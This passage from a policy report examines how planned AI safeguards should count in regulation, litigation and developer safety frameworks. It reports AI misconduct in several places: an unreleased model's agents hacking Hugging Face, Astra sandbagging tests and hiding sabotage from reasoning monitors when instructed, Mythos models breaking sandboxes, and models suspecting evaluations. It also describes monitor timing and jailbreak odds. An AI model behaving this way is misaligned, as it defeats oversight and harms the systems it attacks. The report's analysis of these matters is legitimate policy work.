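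The word "imminent" could give planned safeguards great weight. If attackers would need six months to misuse a model and the developer promises a filter in three, the developer can argue that no disaster is imminent. If the filter is late, the model will already be in use by the time that becomes clear. The test in the leaded petrol case worked better because it let officials act on a small chance of terrible harm before that harm was imminent.

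### Blocking a model that nobody has trained

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader powers at the end of November. His outline for federal legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. It would let the government block training as well as releases.

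Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on choices, including which safeguards developers build and how they test them, and is not "some fixed, random probability of disaster". This is a good reason to estimate residual risk, but a weaker reason to trust a developer's estimate, because the developer makes those choices and profits from the model.

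Officials with the power to block training would face the same problem as the European Commission when it classifies an unfinished model, because developers would have promised most safeguards against misuse but not yet put them in place. Officials might have to block every very capable model if they ignored all these promises, but would rarely block any if they believed them all.

Whether a planned safeguard counts can sensibly depend on when it has to work. During training, a thief can steal a model's weights and the model might escape its test environment, so officials should require working security and containment before training starts. Anthropic says it delayed its next training run partly to improve security. A filter for public users can wait, provided the developer needs a second decision before release and officials remain free to refuse.

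David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but companies that make many small custom models cannot.

A serious objection to letting developers earn lighter duties by proving their safeguards work is that the cost of proof could favor the largest companies. A thorough test that costs $5 million would take 0.05 percent of a year's revenue from a company with $10 billion, but 25 percent from one with $20 million. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller developers, as California did with its $500 million threshold.

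But an exemption should not imply that small models are safe. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. Sacks's objection is about who pays for regulation. It can justify a cheaper test or an exemption, but it doesn't show that promised safeguards reduce the risk.

### When is an injury likely?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI under existing consumer protection law. Under the FTC Act, a business practice is unfair if it causes or is "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

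In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguarding practices and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC has not announced a finding against either company.

The closest precedents concern computer security. *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) arose after hackers broke into a hotel company's systems three times and stole customers' card details. The Third Circuit held that the FTC could treat poor security as an unfair practice. The court described a test that weighs the probability and size of the harm at the company's current level of security against the cost of improving that security.

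Under that approach, working safeguards count from the start. A planned safeguard might also lower the assessed likelihood of a future injury if the company can show that it will arrive in time, but it can't undo an injury that has already happened. If the safeguard is cheap and obvious, the plan may even count against the company as evidence that it could have acted sooner.

Judges have not settled how likely an injury must be. In a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records, the FTC argued that a small chance was enough if the injury would be severe. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit doubted that "likely" could describe a low-probability injury. This matters for AI because the worst harms may be improbable in any given year. If that doubt is correct, a filter that cuts the chance of a disaster from 60 percent to 5 percent could end the case, even if the remaining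 risk is very large.

The FTC Act also bans deception, so a promised safeguard could become the basis of a case. If a company advertises a protection it has not built, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the product without having to predict a catastrophe.

Planned safeguards often become useful when a company settles with the FTC. The agency has required many companies to set up security programmes and pay for regular outside assessments, typically for 20 years. But its orders have to be specific. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it required a reasonable security programme without making clear what the company had to do. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason, while one that specifies the filter, the test and the deadline would have a better chance of being upheld.

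### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. They also say the companies are creating a public nuisance (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

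Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges at the start that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm and no reliable way to control their systems. In terms of the tank formula, the nonprofits claim that q × e is close to zero. The companies can answer with their published frameworks and test results, but the nonprofits can point to AI agents that have already hacked outside organisations despite existing safeguards.

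The complaint also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If he had already allowed for the safeguards he expects companies to build, the figure is worse for the defendants, because it describes the residual risk. An estimate of the unmitigated risk would be much weaker evidence of whether the companies' plans are adequate.

The judge may consider promised safeguards when deciding whether the companies' practices were unlawful or unfair, and again when deciding whether to order them to stop. To show that a practice is unlawful, the nonprofits must prove that it breaks some other law, and a plan to prevent future hacks is no defence to that claim. It is less clear whether such a plan counts against a claim of unfairness, because California courts use several tests in consumer cases, one of them modelled on the FTC's. If the nonprofits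 win on either claim, the judge must decide whether to order the companies to stop. Californian judges generally grant such orders only when the misconduct threatens to continue, so a convincing safeguard could defeat the request even if the earlier conduct was illegal.

OpenAI has already given a court planned safeguards to consider. In September Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the nonprofits' suit, which cites Reuters. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

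The pause lowers the immediate risk more reliably than a promised filter would, because a model can't become more dangerous while nobody is training it. But if the judge refuses Florida's request because of the pause, OpenAI will have less reason to continue it. The oil companies' promises to protect the dunes sagebrush lizard raised the same problem. If Florida proves its case, the judge could make the pause binding and let training resume once independent testers have checked the new safeguards.

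## How do AI developers count their own safeguards, and how well have these held?

California's law and the EU's Code of Practice leave developers to judge how dangerous their own models are and which safeguards are good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make these judgments under documents called safety frameworks. All three first assess what a model can do without safeguards, then whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. They differ on what must already work before they go ahead.

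### OpenAI drops its second score

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to score each model twice for each kind of danger, before and after mitigation. Staff would run the same tests on two versions of the model. The first would have no safeguards and be specially trained for the misuse in question, to find the worst it could do. The second would have its safeguards on.

The score before mitigation determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. On a scale of low, medium, high and critical, OpenAI could release the model only if its score after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. A filter that was only planned could not improve the score after mitigation. In the solvent tank example, OpenAI would have measured the residual risk directly instead of forecasting it from q and e.

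But running the same tests twice only shows the effect of safeguards that change the model's answers. It can't show how well OpenAI catches and bans a customer who spreads an attack over several weeks, or how well it protects the model from theft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the scores with two capability thresholds and a written case about safeguards. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger. Staff test a version that almost never refuses requests and treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, because users may later find ways to draw out more.

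If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI staff write a safeguards report that covers the ways the model could cause harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the risk that remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. The report can start as a description of "planned safeguards", but a High model must have sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it, because it could do serious harm from inside the company's computers.

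Under OpenAI's framework, what competitors do can affect the safeguards OpenAI applies but not the finding of risk. For biological weapons, the High threshold compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a model can cross it even if rival models already offer the same help. If another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

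The rule for Critical models is less clear. OpenAI must halt further development "until we have specified safeguards" that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this wording would let development resume once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, even if it had not implemented them. But the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the better reading is that they must also be working. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

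### Astra reaches the top of the scale

OpenAI needed that response in the summer of 2026. During a test of hacking skill, agents running on one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's tests of a different model, Astra, produced worrying results. The company described what it did next in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026):

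| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new security rules |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
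| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through a browser's defences. The experts then realised this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to defeat the official release.

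The evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The definition of Critical had also become easier to meet. In 2023 a model had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets by itself. The 2025 version changed the first test to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI was still right to make the finding, because a company that waits for every tester to agree will make it too late.

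The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, later supplied stronger evidence. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reported that Astra and its November successor took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the result supports a Critical rating for both models. It ran the tests with safeguards off, so they measure unmitigated risk, not the safety of the public versions.

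OpenAI rated Astra Critical and did not lower the rating when it added safeguards. The company considers the model safe enough to sell with those safeguards, but the underlying hazard remains.

### Safeguards in the wrong place

Once it suspected the danger, OpenAI restricted Astra's development. On 18 August, it said that work involving Astra had to meet its highest security standard, and that a significant number of tasks were still paused because they did not. A plan to move a task somewhere safer was not enough to restart it.

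But OpenAI had already trained the model by then. Before the summer, it had not monitored every training run and every internal use in which models could operate tools. Requiring safeguards during development achieves little if the company discovers the danger near the end. The 2025 framework tried to avoid this by covering models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical as well as those that already are, but that works only if the forecast comes early enough.

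OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, it had a working safeguard but was not using it where it was needed. An official who asks only whether a company has built a filter could miss this, and should also ask which copies of the model run behind the filter.

OpenAI was late in updating the framework itself. In 2025 it said it expected to do so before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way, and the system card for Astra uses the 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient without a published standard for what a Critical model needs. Outsiders can use OpenAI's long published account of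 the safeguards to criticise them, but not to check them against a rule that OpenAI wrote beforehand.

The delay could also have legal effects. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document to show how it complies with Californian and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

### Anthropic separates its plans from its advice

Anthropic began with a stricter promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and release if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

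By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a partial exception that allowed late safeguards if temporary measures reduced the risk enough. The company could release a model above a threshold once it had implemented the required safeguards. If it could not implement them immediately, it had to act promptly to bring the "interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were in place.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version found for this report, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to carry out the industry-wide list alone.

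The difference between what Anthropic recommends to developers and what it plans to do itself is clearest for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that developers make a strong case that even users backed by powerful states could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its search for weaknesses in its safeguards. These steps are useful, but a company could complete them all and still be unable to make that case.

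Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety case, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Like EPA's futility argument, this argument concerns how to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. Anthropic's policy keeps the two separate by requiring the company to acknowledge significant risks "in absolute terms" even when rival models make its own contribution relatively small.

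Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Each must cover the mitigations in place on a given date, how well they work, and the remaining risk. The company then explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. A report may also describe measures that Anthropic plans "to implement shortly", and the company must track and report any noteworthy departure from that description. Anthropic's policy does not define "shortly" or specify how much a planned measure may lower the risk estimate. The American wildlife agencies, by contrast, set nine tests for whether somebody will carry out a promised conservation effort.

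Anthropic puts its longer-term plans in a public roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". In April 2026 it announced that it had achieved two of them, by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It did meet both goals, but that does not show that its models are harder to steal or misuse. Launching the projects makes better security more likely later, and Anthropic sensibly replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

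The rewrite was controversial. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot over more than two years about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

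Both sides can be right, because a company can follow every rule for amending its policy and still remove the part that mattered. The defence therefore weakens the case for counting such promises. The original commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years. An official who relied on it in 2023 to forecast the risk in 2030 would have overestimated q, even if Anthropic was sincere when it made the promise.

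### Google's safety case

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so a finding that a model has reached one is about unmitigated risk. The company runs tests meant to alert staff before a model reaches such a level, so that they have time to prepare a response.

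An early alert gives staff time to plan before a model reaches the level. If the model does reach it, staff write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model's safeguards make the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release, so the company judges its own case. In the September 2025 version, Google extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

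METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out the timing more explicitly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for an imaginary developer. The developer needs security good enough to stop most thieves before it develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks cheaply. Identity checks on outside customers can remain a plan until the developer is ready to let those customers use the model's cyberattack capabilities.

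### A finding about models that do not exist yet

Developers also make findings about future danger. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost. It also applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would otherwise have, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

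"Twice as fast" means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which better algorithms and more computing power make training nine times as effective. At double speed, training would become 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this finding of risk on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

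Acting on a forecast of danger is the opposite of counting a planned safeguard, and it is better justified. If Anthropic is wrong, it will have paid early for security and outside review. If it had waited until the acceleration was obvious, the safeguards might have arrived after the danger, because they take months to build. A forecast of danger can also prove false because the company heeded it and slowed down, which is a good outcome, whereas people are left exposed if a forecast of safety proves false because the company relaxed.

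METR's findings suggest that Anthropic could have acted sooner. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

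METR's estimate does not prove that Anthropic had already observed a doubling under its own definition, which covers overall capabilities and uses a different baseline. But it is close enough to make the difference between "observe" and "expect" seem small. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

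The understatement matters because a company that underestimates its own acceleration can postpone the outside review most likely to correct the mistake. Anthropic's policy requires this review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed important information from the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR access before announcing that it had crossed the threshold, but a regulator should not make outside review of a developer's estimate depend on the estimate itself.

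### From ten minutes to seven hours

Safeguards against misuse have become much harder to defeat, though testers still defeat many of them. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

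That is roughly a fortyfold improvement, but seven hours is still only one working day. The delay might stop somebody who is curious or impulsive, but it would barely hinder a well-funded group with a skilled member. A filter's effectiveness (e) therefore depends partly on who the attackers are.

Astra showed similar progress. OpenAI found that it refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of adversarial requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests covered only the model's own refusals, without the separate filters that OpenAI uses in its products.

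Attackers can try again, as they can with Kimi, so an official should not simply set e at 0.915. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, eight attempts would give attackers about an even chance of succeeding at least once, although OpenAI's other filters and account bans make repeated attempts harder.

OpenAI also hired four private organisations to attack the whole set of safeguards, and gave them more information than an ordinary user would have. None found a bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new weaknesses, which it then addressed, and it expects that some will always exist. The outside tests are good evidence that serious weaknesses were hard to find in the time available, but weaker evidence that they will be hard to find next year, when attackers will have better tools.

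SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards in place. The model refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for Sol. It also refused more harmless requests, 4.7 percent compared with Sol's 1 percent. The unsafe requests that Astra did not refuse, about 17 percent, were not equally dangerous, since answers can differ greatly in how much they help. A company that tightens its filter to catch more of these requests will probably frustrate more doctors and biologists.

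### The monitor and the model

Some safeguards monitor a model as it acts. When OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious behaviour during internal work, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. The model could carry on for about an hour. That may be fast enough to interrupt a long campaign, such as the attack on an operating system that Astra took about 12 hours to build, but an agent can delete files in seconds.

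Monitoring of public users can pause a conversation automatically, but it runs while the model works, so harm can happen before the pause. It does not cover every way of connecting to Astra, and for some connections it can send an alert but cannot stop the agent.

Much of this monitoring depends on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in ordinary tests. Astra may therefore be less inclined to misbehave, but its developers may also be less able to notice if it does.

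An AI model can become better at evading safeguards simply by becoming more capable, so the same monitor may work less well on the next model. Officials who count a planned monitor as reducing risk would need to predict how well it will work on a model that nobody has tested yet, and past results would probably make them too optimistic.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests are most useful if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 looked encouraging. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or passwords from outside the permitted area in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

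But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases.

Suppose testers run 100 such scenarios and see no bad behaviour. If all 100 are good evidence about ordinary use, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 percent. If only four count, because the rest showed signs of suspicion, they can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 53 percent. At that rate, testers would need about 2,500 scenarios to get 100 without any sign of suspicion.

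This is a worst case, because a model may consider that it is in a test and still behave exactly as it would anyway. The 96 percent figure shows that good behaviour in tests gives less assurance than it used to, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is hiding anything. Anthropic says that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In September OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card, writing that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

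### Waiting for the filter

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Under this decision, Anthropic does not count a promised filter as a safeguard, so customers have to wait for a better one that works.

The pause protects well against misuse by the public, who can't access the models, but less well against theft or a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because Anthropic can still use new models internally. For those dangers, the company is relying on its security and monitoring. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which gives staff a short time to find problems.

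Anthropic also has not said how good the filters must become. A pause that ends when the company is satisfied could last a week or a year, and the pressure to end it will grow if competitors keep releasing models. The promise would be easier to rely on if Anthropic published a test that outsiders could run.

### Giving defenders a head start

If safeguards fail, or if a developer releases a model without any, people can still reduce the damage. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They argue that controls on models block good uses along with bad ones, and become less practical as more developers learn to build such models.

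"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects, none of which change what the model can do. For cyberattacks, police might deter criminals, software companies might fix the flaws that criminals exploit, and hospitals might keep backups so they can recover.

Under its framework, OpenAI has some room to consider this kind of adaptation when it decides which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, so OpenAI might not track a danger if society could repair the harm in time. Once OpenAI tracks a danger, adaptations such as better hospital backups do not change a model's capability rating.

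An AI developer can give defenders a dangerous tool first, whereas climate adaptation mostly happens without the polluter's help. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had about two months' lead over the public.

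The evidence on what they gained is limited. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This is a problem for Glasswing because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they benefit less than attackers from knowing how to exploit it. The evidence that Mythos was dangerous is stronger than the evidence that early access made the world much safer.

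OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak Blue, for organisations and security workers whose identity it has verified. Members can ask Astra to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, which helps them decide what to fix first. Astra completed 92 percent of such tasks for members, against 2.4 percent under the ordinary safeguards. A criminal who got into the programme could use the same help, so the benefit to defenders depends on how well OpenAI checks its members.

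Finding a flaw also protects no one until the software maker fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose defenders find 80 percent of the flaws that attackers would have used, software makers fix 80 percent of those in time, and users install 80 percent of the fixes. Together, these steps remove only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the exposure. Installing the fixes is often the hardest step for a small hospital, which may run old equipment and have nobody to update it. A regulator who wants to give credit for this adaptation should look at how many hospitals have installed the fixes, because the number of flaws that Mythos or Astra has found is a poor guide to that.
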